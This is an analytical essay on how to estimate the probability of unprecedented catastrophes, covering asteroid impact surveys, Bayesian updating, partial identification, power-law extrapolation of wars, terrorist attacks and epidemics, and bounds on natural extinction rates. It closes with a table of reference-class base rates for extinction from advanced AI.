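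In 2003 Norton said only that the chain of justifications might end harmlessly, perhaps in "brute facts of experience". Norton's *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* gives a fuller reply. Scientists can assume a licensing fact provisionally, but they must give up the inference if they don't later find independent support for that fact. In a mature science, the facts support one another in a tangled network, so they don't all have to rest on a first fact.

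This may not satisfy Kelly, who could ask why mutual support should count as evidence when every part of it came from induction. But it is good enough for judging a risk estimate. Researchers in a young field may assume that the small failures they see resemble the large one they fear, provided they can check this later. If the catastrophe would be the only test of that assumption, they cannot meet Norton's condition in time.

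People can also agree on all the facts and still disagree about how much evidence is enough. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022) argues that the central disputes about induction are about its proper standards and aims. Testing an estimate cannot show how secure it must be before a government acts on it.

### Learning about one system from another

The philosopher Daniel Steel has studied how researchers apply results from one system to another, mainly in biology and social science. Steel defines extrapolation as starting with knowledge of a causal relationship in one population and trying to draw a reliable conclusion about that relationship in another (quoted in Reiss 2017). One of Steel's examples is aflatoxins, poisons produced by certain moulds, which cause cancer in rats but not, as far as researchers could find, in mice. Researchers wanted to know whether humans respond more like rats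 or mice, but they could not ethically feed people the poison.

The simplest approach is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a known reason why it should not. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, points out that the less a researcher knows about two systems, the fewer differences she can name, so her ignorance makes the extrapolation look better. A more careful researcher would first check that the systems are alike in the ways that matter, but this seems to require the knowledge of the target that she was hoping to get from the model. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. Khosrowi, in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that several recent methods in economics fall into it.

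Steel's solution is to compare only the stages of the process where an important difference is likely to appear, a method that Trott, following Steel, calls comparative process tracing. In the aflatoxin research, the first phase of metabolism was similar in mice, rats and humans. In the next phase, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Researchers also found that the poison damaged DNA in similar ways in rats and in human cells in the laboratory. They could therefore conclude that rats were the better model for humans without observing the whole process in a person.

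The systems do not have to match exactly. *Models and mechanisms* requires any good account of extrapolation to explain how it can work even when there are causally relevant differences. Human cells showed more of one kind of DNA damage than rats did, which Trott takes as a sign that the effect in rats may be a lower limit for the effect in humans. (Trott adds a caution, which is that the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells in living animals.)

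Researchers who study impacts also observe only some stages of the process, such as asteroids in orbit and harvests failing after an eruption. They have no comparable observations of how a modern society would respond, so that stage remains the most uncertain.

### Five tests

An estimate of an unprecedented risk may reason from one kind of event to another, from the past to the future, and from small events to large ones. On Norton's account, each step needs a fact to license it. Steel's circle raises the question of how anyone could learn about the catastrophe beforehand, and Steel also warns that an intervention can change the system under study. These considerations lead to five tests:

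1. The same generating process produces the events that people count and the event that they forecast.
2. The process runs at a stable rate, or at one that changes in a known way.
3. Small events are informative about large ones.
4. Data that people can gather before any catastrophe can move the estimate.
5. Human choices do not alter the process that people are measuring.

One part of an estimate can pass a test that another part fails. The probability of an asteroid catastrophe combines an impact rate with a judgement about how many people an impact would kill, and the impact rate does much better on such tests than the judgement does.

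One check is whether the same process produces both the known cases and the new risk. The asteroid impact rate passes, since large and small asteroids come mostly from the same belt and move under the same gravity. A count of asteroids is a poor guide to the number of long-period comets or objects from other stars, which have different origins. The death toll from an impact depends on different processes, such as trade and government.

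The asteroid impact rate is stable enough to use in a forecast, since the record of lunar craters makes a large change within a century very unlikely. The accident rate of a young technology may not be. If a technology caused 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 accidents in its first five years, the average is 6.2 a year, but if the doubling continues there will be 32 in the sixth. A forecaster has to know why the number is doubling and when the doubling will stop.

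Astronomers can count large asteroids directly, but they have to extrapolate the effects of an impact from smaller explosions. A thousand more explosions like Tunguska would give them a very good estimate of blast damage but almost no information about famine, because none of those explosions would darken the sky for a year, as a large impact could.

### Evidence from before a catastrophe

An invented example can show how data gathered before a catastrophe change an estimate. Ana and Ben both want to know how often objects over 1 km hit the Earth. They agree that each object has a probability of 1.88 × 10⁻⁹ of hitting in any year, but Ana expects 100 such objects and Ben expects 10,000. So Ana estimates one impact every 5.3 million years on average, and Ben estimates one every 53,000 years.

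Neither is certain. Each gives every possible number of objects, N, a credence in proportion to e^(−N/m), where m is the number he or she expects. Now a survey that can detect a fraction f of the objects finds k of them. If there are N objects, the probability of this result is proportional to (fN)ᵏ e^(−fN). Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing credences in the light of evidence, multiplies each starting credence by this probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number that Ana or Ben should now expect is

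(k + 1) / (f + 1/m).

The table shows what happens if there are really 830 objects and each survey finds about as many as it should.

| Share of objects the survey can detect | Objects found | Number Ana expects | Number Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No survey | – | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 8 | 450 | 891 |
| 10% | 83 | 764 | 839 |
| 50% | 415 | 816 | 832 |

After the largest survey, Ana expects an impact every 650,000 years and Ben every 640,000. Ana initially gave only about a 1 in 4,000 chance that there were more than 830 objects, but the evidence was strong enough to change her mind. If she had given those numbers a probability of exactly zero, no survey could have changed it. Although neither of them saw an impact, the count changed both estimates because they agreed on what fraction of objects the survey could detect and on how the number of objects determines the impact rate.

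Waiting for impacts would have taught them almost nothing. To see why, treat their two original rates as rival hypotheses, H₁ and H₂. For any evidence E, Bayes' rule can be written as

new odds = old odds × P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂),

where the fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A century without an impact has a probability of 0.99998 at Ana's rate and 0.998 at Ben's. The likelihood ratio is about 1.002, so a quiet century barely changes the odds.

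For some hypotheses the ratio is exactly 1. Suppose a technology grows more powerful every year. On the "harmless" hypothesis, no version will ever cause a catastrophe. On the "threshold" hypothesis, versions below a certain power cannot cause one, but the first version above it certainly will. Nobody has yet built a version above it. Both hypotheses give a probability of 1 to the record so far, which contains no catastrophe, so the likelihood ratio is

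1 / 1 = 1.

The likelihood ratio is still 1 after ten or a thousand more years below the threshold, so if Ana starts with a credence of 1% in the threshold hypothesis and Ben with 90%, they will disagree just as much at the end.

A clean record can be good evidence against other hypotheses. If a technology had a constant 2% probability of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of 50 years without one would be only 36%. Fifty such years would therefore cut the odds of this hypothesis, relative to the hypothesis that the technology is harmless, to about a third of what they were. Even the threshold hypothesis becomes testable if its supporters can also predict something about weaker versions of the technology, such as a particular way they will fail in tests. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* argues that we cannot decide between rival views about AI in this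 way with the evidence so far.

### When the data leave a range

Economists have terms for this difference. They call a quantity point-identified if enough data would narrow it to one value, whatever people believed at first, and partially identified if even unlimited data would leave a range of possible values. Charles Manski began a systematic programme of research on partial identification in 1989. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that the range consists of all the values that could have produced the same data, given the assumptions a researcher is willing to make. *Recent Developments in Partial Identification* (Kline and Tamer, 2022) treats point identification as the special case in which only one value remains.

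Rounding gives a simple example, adapted from Jiang (2016), *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification*. If people report their ages in completed years and the average is 40, their true average age is between 40 and 41. Asking a million more people would fix the reported average more precisely, but the range would still be a year wide. A researcher could assume that birthdays are spread evenly over the year, which gives about 40.5. That assumption is easy to believe, but stronger assumptions generally make a conclusion less credible. Manski calls this trade-off "The Law of Decreasing Credibility" in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*.

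In the technology example, suppose good evidence persuades both Ana and Ben that there is a 40% probability of someone building a version above the threshold this century. Each multiplies 40% by their credence in the threshold hypothesis to get the probability of a catastrophe, which is 0.4% for Ana and 36% for Ben. The evidence rules out only probabilities above 40%. Jiang proves a general result that, with enough data, a person's final opinion is approximately her starting opinion restricted to the range the data allow. Ana and Ben could each report a precise number, but the precision would come from their starting opinions.

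Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, finds that underdetermination is highly consequential for predictions about society. It also affects the asteroid figure. Surveys can determine a single value for the number of large asteroids if astronomers correctly measure their brightness and albedo. But the probability of a catastrophe can only be narrowed to a range, from about 1 in 180,000 to 1 in 6,400 per century, because the catastrophe threshold is uncertain. The range is still useful because every value in it is well below 1 in 1,000.

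### The missing "no action" baseline

An asteroid's motion does not depend on what anyone believes about it. Astronomers can calculate what will happen if nobody intervenes, and then how much a deflection mission would help. Suppose an asteroid has a 10% probability of hitting the Earth without a mission and 1% with one, a reduction of 9 percentage points. An official who saw only the 1%, because everyone assumed that the mission would go ahead, might cancel it as unnecessary, which would raise the probability to 10%. She needs to see the 10% figure, the "no action" baseline, to avoid this mistake.

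Such a baseline is much harder to define for a technology that people build and regulate. If "no action" means that nobody does anything, nobody builds the technology and it poses no risk. It could instead mean that companies develop the technology without any effort to make it safe. But companies need their products to work reliably and do what customers want, so some safety effort is part of ordinary development, and no one can cleanly separate the two. The remaining option is to assume that everyone carries on as they do now. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, assume roughly this, namely that people will be about as committed to reducing a risk as they were when someone estimated it.

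Rowe and Beard also point out that an estimate can change the risk. If people overestimate the probability of a catastrophe, they will probably do more to prevent it, which makes it less likely. If a forecast of 20% frightens a government into action, the true risk may then be 5%, even if 20% would have been correct had nobody published the forecast.

Interventions can change a system so that earlier measurements no longer apply. Steel's example is an irrigation project in a Malaysian village, described by the anthropologist James Scott. The project let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one, and at first it made both rich and poor villagers better off. But landowners now had to harvest quickly, so they rented machines and hired fewer labourers. They also had less reason to hold the feasts and pay the bonuses that had secured them workers. An economist who understood the village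 perfectly before the project could still have predicted its effects badly. Similarly, an accident rate measured under one set of safety rules may not hold after the rules change.

Hájek's conditional probabilities are a partial remedy. A forecaster can estimate the probability of a catastrophe given each policy, and the official can compare the estimates. Climate researchers similarly make separate projections for different emissions paths. Conditional estimates are harder to make than a single estimate because the forecaster has to say how people would react to each policy. The asteroid figure also needs an assumption about food stores when it includes deaths, but "no deflection and no extra food" at least describes clearly what people would do.

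### Is a physical theory necessary?

Asteroids do well on these tests largely because of physics, which may seem to suggest that any unprecedented risk needs a physical theory before it can have a trustworthy probability. Ana and Ben could learn about impacts from a count of objects only because the theory of gravity connects the objects to impacts. Norton illustrates how far that theory can reach with the discovery of Neptune in the nineteenth century. Astronomers used disturbances in the motion of Uranus to work out where an unknown planet must be, which they could not have done by counting the planets they already knew.

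But researchers have made sound inferences without much theory. Kelly cites the philosopher Marc Lange, who collected examples from astronomy and macroecology, the study of large-scale patterns among living things. In these examples, scientists with very little theory observed a regularity and were justified in extending it to cases they had not examined. Insurers do not need a theory of why young drivers crash, because accidents are common and each year's claims show how good the last estimate was. The aflatoxin researchers compared a few stages of a disease without a complete theory of cancer. A good physical theory is not always enough either, since no theory of impacts can predict whether a government would survive a famine.

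A physical theory is therefore only one way to pass the tests. Insurers manage without one because they see the outcome thousands of times, which nobody can do with an unprecedented catastrophe. Researchers who study such a catastrophe need an account of its causes that connects what they can observe now to what they fear. The account can be incomplete and doesn't have to come from physics, but it has to make predictions that could turn out wrong before the catastrophe happens.

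## Estimating the largest wars and epidemics from smaller ones

Wars and epidemics show how much researchers can estimate with plenty of data but no established theory of what produces the largest events. Historians have recorded hundreds of each, and both follow a regular size-frequency relation, as asteroids do. If the records were enough on their own, researchers could extend that relation to estimate the probability of a war or epidemic that would kill everyone.

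### Power-law tails

The tail of a distribution is the part that covers its largest events. In a power-law tail, the share of events that exceed a size x is

S(x) = (x / m)^(−β),

where m is the size at which the tail begins and β is its exponent. If β is 1, one in ten of the events that kill more than 1,000 people kills more than 10,000, and one in ten of those kills more than 100,000. The ratio stays the same however large the events become. Most familiar quantities behave differently. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, according to Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be only 17 cm tall.

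A smaller exponent makes very large events more common. The table shows what share of events that kill more than 1 million people would kill more than 10 million, and what share would kill 8 billion, roughly everyone alive.

| Exponent β | Share that kill more than 10 million | Share that kill 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 90 |
| 0.7 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 540 |
| 1.0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 8,000 |

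An event that kills 8 billion people is 8,000 times larger than one that kills 1 million, so the last column is 8,000 raised to the power β. The choice of exponent changes the answer by a factor of about three when extrapolating to events ten times larger, and by a factor of about 90 when extrapolating to the death of everyone alive. The exponent's standard error is roughly β/√n, where n is the number of events in the tail, so halving the error takes four times as many events.

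No event can kill more people than are alive, but a power law has no upper limit. With an exponent of 0.5, about a third of events over 8 billion deaths would also exceed 80 billion. When the exponent is 1 or less, the average size of an event is infinite, because rare enormous events add so much to it. A cap makes the average finite, but its value depends on where the cap is set. For events that kill more than 1 million people, with an exponent of 0.5, the average is 89 million deaths if the cap is 8 billion and 28 million if it is 800 million.

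Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, take the world's population, then 7.2 billion, as the upper limit for a war and transform the death counts to allow for it. A transformation that does the job is

φ(y) = m − H ln((H − y) / (H − m)),

where y is the number of deaths and H the population. It hardly changes the figures for past wars, but it stretches the scale near the limit. A war with 4 billion deaths would count as 5.8 billion, and one with 7.1 billion as 31 billion. A researcher can then fit an ordinary power law to the stretched figures and convert the results back.

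The estimate depends heavily on how we treat the cap. Suppose again that the exponent is 0.5, the population is 8 billion and the tail starts at 1 million deaths. If we ignore the cap, 1 in 85 of these events kills more than 90% of humanity. If we stretch the scale, the share is about 1 in 140, and if we cut the curve off at 8 billion and rescale the rest, it is 1 in 1,600. We cannot determine from past events which treatment is right, since none of them came anywhere near the cap.

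### Wars between states

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist who died in 1953, proposed that wars break out at a constant average rate and that their sizes follow a power law. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested this idea on the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. The measure of size is battle deaths, which leaves out civilians. It ranges from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million in the Second World War. A power law fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, and its exponent is 0.53 ± 0.07. (Clauset gives it as 1.53, because the usual formula for the density of a power law has an exponent one higher than the formula above.)

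These figures are enough for a rough forecast. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, or about 52 per century, and 51 of the 95 wars were in the tail, so a century should bring about 28 wars of that size. The share of them that reach the size of the Second World War is

(16,634,907 / 7,061)^(−0.53) ≈ 1 in 61.

That makes an average of 0.46 such wars per century, which gives a 37% probability of at least one in a century. Clauset gets 43% from a fuller calculation, which refits the model to many resampled versions of the data.

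The Second World War is in the data, so this forecast stays within the range of experience. Extending the same line to 8 billion battle deaths, with no cap, gives a probability of about 1.7% per century. An exponent of 0.60 instead of 0.53 lowers the figure to 0.65%, and an exponent of 0.46 raises it to 4.5%. Clauset made a similar extension to a war with a billion battle deaths and got a median forecast of 1,339 years until such a war, with a range from about 400 to 11,000. But in an interview for Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset said that no one should use such figures as predictions. Their purpose was to test whether the rules of war could always have been the same. If they had been, human history is long enough that a billion-death war should probably have happened already. For most of history, fewer than a billion people were alive, which is itself a reason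 to expect the top of the curve to change over time.

Even the last two centuries of data don't establish whether large wars have become less likely. From 1823 to 1939, a war with at least 26,625 battle deaths began every 6.2 years on average. From 1940 to 2003, one began every 12.8 years. Clauset simulated many histories in which the underlying process never changed, and 62% of them contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the one after 1940. The record is therefore consistent with either an unchanged danger or a moderate fall, and the recent pattern would have to last another century before researchers could statistically distinguish it from luck.

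Spagat and van Weezel question the choice of measure. In *On the decline of war*, they count battle deaths per 100,000 of the world's population, which they consider the right unit for asking how likely a random person is to die in a war. Clauset objects that dividing by a fast-growing population nearly always produces an apparent decline, and that it assumes doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. A statistician at the University of Oslo analysed the same data and reached partly different conclusions from Clauset's. Clauset calls it "a profound mystery" that the sizes and frequency of wars seem so stable when population, technology and the number of states have changed so much.

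### How a war becomes large

A theory of escalation might explain the pattern and show where it ends. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) measures how much battle deaths changed from one year to the next in wars from 1946 to 2008. If a war has 2,000 battle deaths in its first year, and the yearly number then triples, doubles and halves, the total over four years is 26,000 (2,000 + 6,000 + 12,000 + 6,000). The paper finds that in each further year of fighting there is about a 10% risk that deaths roughly double and a 1% risk that they grow at least tenfold. Simulated wars without such jumps did not match the sizes of real ones.

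When a civil war kills more than about 500 people in a year, it tends to become less violent the next year, so very large civil wars are rarer than they would otherwise be. The team found no such tendency in wars between states, but only 22 of those had suitable yearly data. To simulate wars between states, the team took the changes seen in civil wars, made the first year 20 times deadlier and applied two changes per step instead of one. This reproduced the sizes of past wars well, but because the team adapted the model to match those wars, the match is weak evidence about a war far larger than any of them.

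The model also describes how fighting grows but doesn't explain why governments escalate or stop. When the team used it to forecast hypothetical civil wars in the United States, China, India and Nigeria, most simulated death tolls fell between 1,000 and 1 million, a very wide range for a type of war with hundreds of past cases.

The choice of what to count can matter even more. The online essay *Can a war cause human extinction?* uses the share of humanity that wars kill in a single year, because births replace many of the dead in a long war. Its best guess for the probability that war causes extinction is about 6 in 100 trillion per year, nearly 3 billion times lower than the rough figure above for a war with 8 billion battle deaths. The essay is right that 8 billion deaths spread over a century would not mean extinction. But its requirement that a war kill everyone within one year is too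 strict, because a war that killed 90% of the remaining population every year would end humanity in about ten years.

### Terrorist attacks

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people in New York, more than five times as many as the next-largest attack in a database covering 1968 to 2007. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) used the other attacks to estimate how likely one that large was. They removed it from the list of 13,274 deadly attacks and fitted a power law to the rest. For the roughly 994 attacks that killed at least 10 people, the exponent was 1.4, so the expected share killing at least 2,749 is (2,749/10)^(−1.4), or 1 in 2,600. The probability of at least one such attack in the whole period is therefore about 32%.

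Other curves fitted the data about equally well. Two versions of the power law put the probability of such an attack at 30% and 35%. A stretched exponential gave 19% and a log-normal 11%; both eventually fall faster than any power law. None of these estimates makes the attack extremely unlikely, but they differ by a factor of three. They differ this much after extrapolating only about five times beyond the next-largest attack, and the gap would keep widening at larger sizes.

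The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, extended the power law to an attack that kills all of humanity and got a probability of 3 in a billion over 50 years, but gave reasons not to take it seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude, and the extension adds seven more. A slight downward bend in the line could make the probability at least a thousand times smaller. The exponent also varied during the period, between about 0.5 and 2 on the scale used here. An attack that kills 8 billion people would be 4,000 times less likely than one that kills 500 if the exponent were 0.5, and about 256 trillion times less likely if it were 2.

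Clauset and Woodard also forecast the probability of another attack of at least that size between 2012 and 2021. They put it at 4–12% if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% if there were about 2,000, and 64–94% if there were 10,000. The annual number of attacks affected the forecast more than the choice of curve did, and it was hard to predict. It had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

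The forecasts can be checked in principle, but one decade is a weak test. At 2,000 attacks a year, ten years without such an attack would be only 1.5 times as likely under the 19% forecast as under the 46% one.

Paddock (2013) reports in *Editorial* that other statisticians questioned whether terrorist attacks are independent events from an unchanging distribution. One published comment, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), cites research in which attacks cluster. It also illustrates how history can mislead with the example that someone relying only on past data in 1864 would have expected no American president to be assassinated in the next 40 years, but three were.

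### Epidemics

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, studied 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They had death counts for 182 of them, and another 108 had killed fewer than 10,000 people. They measured each epidemic's intensity, the share of the world's population it killed per year. The tail of the intensities follows a power law with an exponent of 0.71, and the intensities span almost four orders of magnitude.

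The team did not assume a constant rate, because the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold. By their formula, about 1 epidemic in 285 is at least as intense as the influenza of 1918–1920, which killed 5.7 people per thousand per year. They estimate that such an epidemic now occurs once every 400 years on average, which implies about 0.7 new epidemics of any size per year. Around 1918, when epidemics were more frequent, the average interval was 91 years. If new diseases emerge three times as often in the future as they do now, the average interval would be 127 years.

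The narrow 95% range for the 400-year figure, 332 to 489 years, comes from varying each recorded intensity by up to 50%. It does not include the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape or that modern epidemics behave differently. Because the team deliberately left out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, it used none after 1945 to fit the curve, and the result describes how diseases spread when medicine can do little about them.

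Medicine and public health can considerably change estimates of how often severe epidemics occur. COVID-19 killed about 0.33 people per thousand per year, and in the model an epidemic of that intensity occurs every 59 years on average. Marani and colleagues cite modelling in which deaths in some countries would have been up to eight times higher without restrictions. An epidemic eight times as intense would occur every 209 years on average, and they use this figure to estimate a 38% probability of seeing a pandemic like COVID-19 in a 100-year lifetime.

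In an earlier conference abstract with the same title, Marani and colleagues (2021) estimated that pandemics that kill most of humanity would now occur on average less than 12,000 years apart, assuming that a vaccine or treatment takes a year to arrive. The main text of the journal article has no such estimate. An epidemic that killed half the world in a year would be almost 90 times as intense as the highest intensity on record, 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year. Researchers have proposed mechanisms that produce power laws for single diseases in small populations, but Marani and colleagues know of none that explains the pattern across diseases worldwide.

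### What could change the largest events

Nuclear weapons could make the largest wars more common than the curve implies. They were used in only one of Clauset's 95 wars, the Second World War, and a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people without years of gradual escalation. Deterrence would make large wars rarer if fear of nuclear war keeps the great powers from fighting. But it could also mislead anyone fitting a curve, because fewer large wars would make the tail look thinner and lower the estimated probability of the largest war, even as weapons made that war more destructive.

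Epidemics have a similar problem. Four centuries of natural epidemics are poor evidence about engineered ones, because natural pathogens come from animal reservoirs or earlier outbreaks, whereas people would choose the properties of an engineered pathogen. Better vaccines could also make the worst natural epidemics rarer than the record suggests.

There may also be a natural limit on deaths well below the world's population. A war might end when governments can no longer supply their armies, and an epidemic may run out of people it can easily reach. The frequency of asteroids also falls faster with size among the largest ones, but astronomers can count those. No war has killed a billion people, and no law like that of gravity predicts what governments would do after 100 million deaths.

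Fitting a curve to past deaths would have badly underestimated the risk from asteroids. Recorded impacts have killed hardly anyone, so the curve would give a negligible probability to an impact that kills a quarter of humanity, far below the 1 in 16,000 per century that astronomers estimate at the nominal threshold for catastrophe.

### Forecasts for somewhat larger events

The method's predictions can be tested within or just beyond the range of the data. Clauset and Woodard's exponent implies about four terrorist attacks with 500 or more deaths between 1968 and 2007. Their database has two of about that size or larger, a shortfall that would occur by chance roughly one time in five. Clauset's figures imply a war between states with more than 100,000 battle deaths about every 15 years, so a few decades of data would reveal a large error.

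The method also corrects averages that leave out the largest events. The 38 wars between states since 1946 killed an average of about 93,000 people each in battle. That is far above the toll of a typical war (the median since 1823 is 7,900), but far too low as a long-run average, because the Second World War alone adds 175,000 to the average for all 95 wars since 1823. Similarly, a health ministry that looked only at the decades before 2020 might have prepared for nothing worse than a bad influenza season. The estimate of one epidemic as intense as COVID-19 every 59 years is a better basis for deciding how many hospital beds to keep in reserve, and it does not depend on the far end of the curve.

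## Using natural extinction rates as a base rate for technological risks

Human extinction from natural causes is very improbable in any given year, and some people use this low probability as a starting estimate for the dangers of new technology. The evidence for the natural rate is stronger than the evidence for the probability of the most extreme wars or epidemics, because researchers can calculate an upper limit from how long humans have survived, without extrapolating from smaller events. But this limit applies only to dangers that humans faced during that time.

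### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

One way to estimate the natural risk is to add up the probabilities of known hazards, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, but this may leave out hazards that nobody knows about. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoided this problem by using how long humans have survived all natural hazards together. They took this to be 200,000 years, rounding up from the age of fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia, which are about 195,000 years old.

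Suppose that the yearly rate of extinction, m, has always been the same. The probability of surviving for t years is then

e^(−mt).

This probability is also the likelihood of the rate m, which measures how well that rate predicts our survival. Humans would have had an 82% chance of lasting 200,000 years at a rate of 1 in a million per year, but only about a 1 in 500 million chance at 1 in 10,000 per year.

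To get a bound, one has to decide how low the likelihood must be before rejecting a rate. If the cut-off is one tenth of the likelihood of a rate near zero, then e^(−mt) = 0.1, and

m = ln 10 / t = 2.303 / 200,000 ≈ 1 in 87,000 per year.

A much stricter cut-off of one in a million gives 1 in 14,000. The bound becomes lower if the record starts earlier.

| Start of the record | Years of survival | Yearly bound (cut-off 1 in 10) | Yearly bound (cut-off 1 in a million) |
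|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. The probability that the true rate is above the bound depends on what someone believed beforehand, so the cut-off of one tenth does not by itself make that probability 10%. It is 10% for someone who began by treating all rates as equally credible, but about 0.6% for someone who began by giving equal credence to each tenfold range between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 100.

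Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their bound of 1 in 87,000 per year against other evidence. The highest estimate they cite for typical mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or about 1 in 560,000 per year for each species. The median species in the human family lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Both fit the bound. One estimate puts eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres at one every 17,000 years, which is more frequent than the bound. But at that rate, about a dozen have happened since modern humans appeared, so most of them cannot be deadly enough to cause extinction.

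### Survivorship bias

If science takes a very long time to develop, any species that has scientists will find a long record of survival behind it, even if it was in great danger all along. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried four models of how long science might take to develop, to see how far this effect could distort the bound.

In the simplest model, a species develops science by chance, at a constant rate. Even if this would normally take billions of years, the likelihood becomes e^(−mt)(1 + mt), and the bound rises only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000. The effect is small because a species in great danger can only develop science if it does so quickly. Suppose that such species last 1,000 years on average, while science takes a million years on average. Very few would ever develop science, and those that did would typically take about 1,000 years, since the slower ones would have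 died out first. Their scientists would find that their species had survived for about 1,000 years, whereas ours has survived for 200,000.

This reasoning fails if science always takes the same, long time to develop. If it takes exactly 195,000 years, only the other 5,000 years of our record are evidence, and the bound weakens to about 1 in 2,200 per year. Models that make early science almost impossible have a similar problem. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find these models implausible, partly because the timing of similar developments has varied so much. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but modern behaviour did not become widespread in Europe and western Asia until about 45,000 years ago. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) rejects the claim that this kind of survivorship bias distorts estimates of catastrophic risk.

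A more serious limitation is that people no longer live as they did for most of those 200,000 years. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) argues that the harm from a natural hazard now depends on how well a global economy withstands it, and that deep history contains little evidence about that. Civilization in any form is only about 10,000 years old. Even if we treated it as a single, unchanging civilization that has never collapsed, the survival formula would still allow a yearly risk of collapse as high as 1 in 4,300.

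The bound on natural extinction rates is still useful when technology makes an old hazard worse, as when modern travel spreads a disease that would once have stayed local. Suppose someone claims that natural diseases now have a yearly probability of more than 1 in 1,000 of causing extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that this would require modern conditions to have made the danger at least 14 times greater, using their most cautious bound, or 870 times greater, using their lowest. Readers can then ask the person making the claim to explain the increase.

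### The same formula for new technologies

A wholly new hazard has no earlier rate to compare with. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that they can give no similar guarantee for risks that our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear war or climate change caused by humans. The formula shows why. Let n be the natural rate of extinction and a the rate that a new technology adds. If the technology has existed for s years, the probability of surviving both periods is

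e^(−200,000n) × e^(−(n + a)s).

The part for the first 200,000 years does not contain a, so only the last s years are evidence about the technology.

Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, since 1945. With the cut-off of one tenth, the formula leaves open a yearly risk of up to about 2.8%. A risk that high would make extinction within a century about 94% probable. The bound is 37% per year for a five-year-old technology and 54% for a three-year-old one, so the formula excludes almost nothing for new technologies.

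Even these bounds apply only to the average risk over the period. The risk has probably not been constant, since the number of nuclear warheads has fallen from more than 70,000 at its peak in the 1980s to about 12,500 now, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh.

A weak bound is also not evidence of danger. Baum describes a rule of thumb for estimating the annual probability of something that has never happened, which is to divide 1 by three times the number of years without it. This gives about 2 in a million per year for natural extinction. For nuclear weapons, which were 77 years old when Baum was writing, it gives about 0.4% per year. The second figure is thousands of times higher only because the record is shorter. The same rule would give any one-year-old invention, however harmless, a 33% probability of causing extinction in the next year.

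Anyone who thinks a technology is more dangerous than nature needs evidence beyond natural extinction rates. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer an example from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the extinction risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper bound for natural causes. But Kennedy's odds were a personal judgement, and the one in a thousand is an assumption. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating human-made risks involves far more speculation than evaluating natural ones.

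### Reference classes for AI

If the natural record cannot provide a base rate for AI, another reference class might. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff compiled several reference classes for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses humans. The table shows the resulting probabilities of extinction within 50 years, except for products, where it shows the share with a serious defect.

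| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Harm from existing AI systems | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Product defects | almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Species facing a more capable newcomer | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |

Asteroids are among the known extinction threats, but the highest probability in that class, 0.056%, is for bioterrorism. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) describe their estimates in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* as initial guesses. Freitas-Groff took from them a power law that extends to 8 billion deaths, dropped a subjective adjustment that had lowered the result, and multiplied the yearly figure by 50. The highest "known" risk is therefore based on a kind of extrapolation that works poorly for wars.

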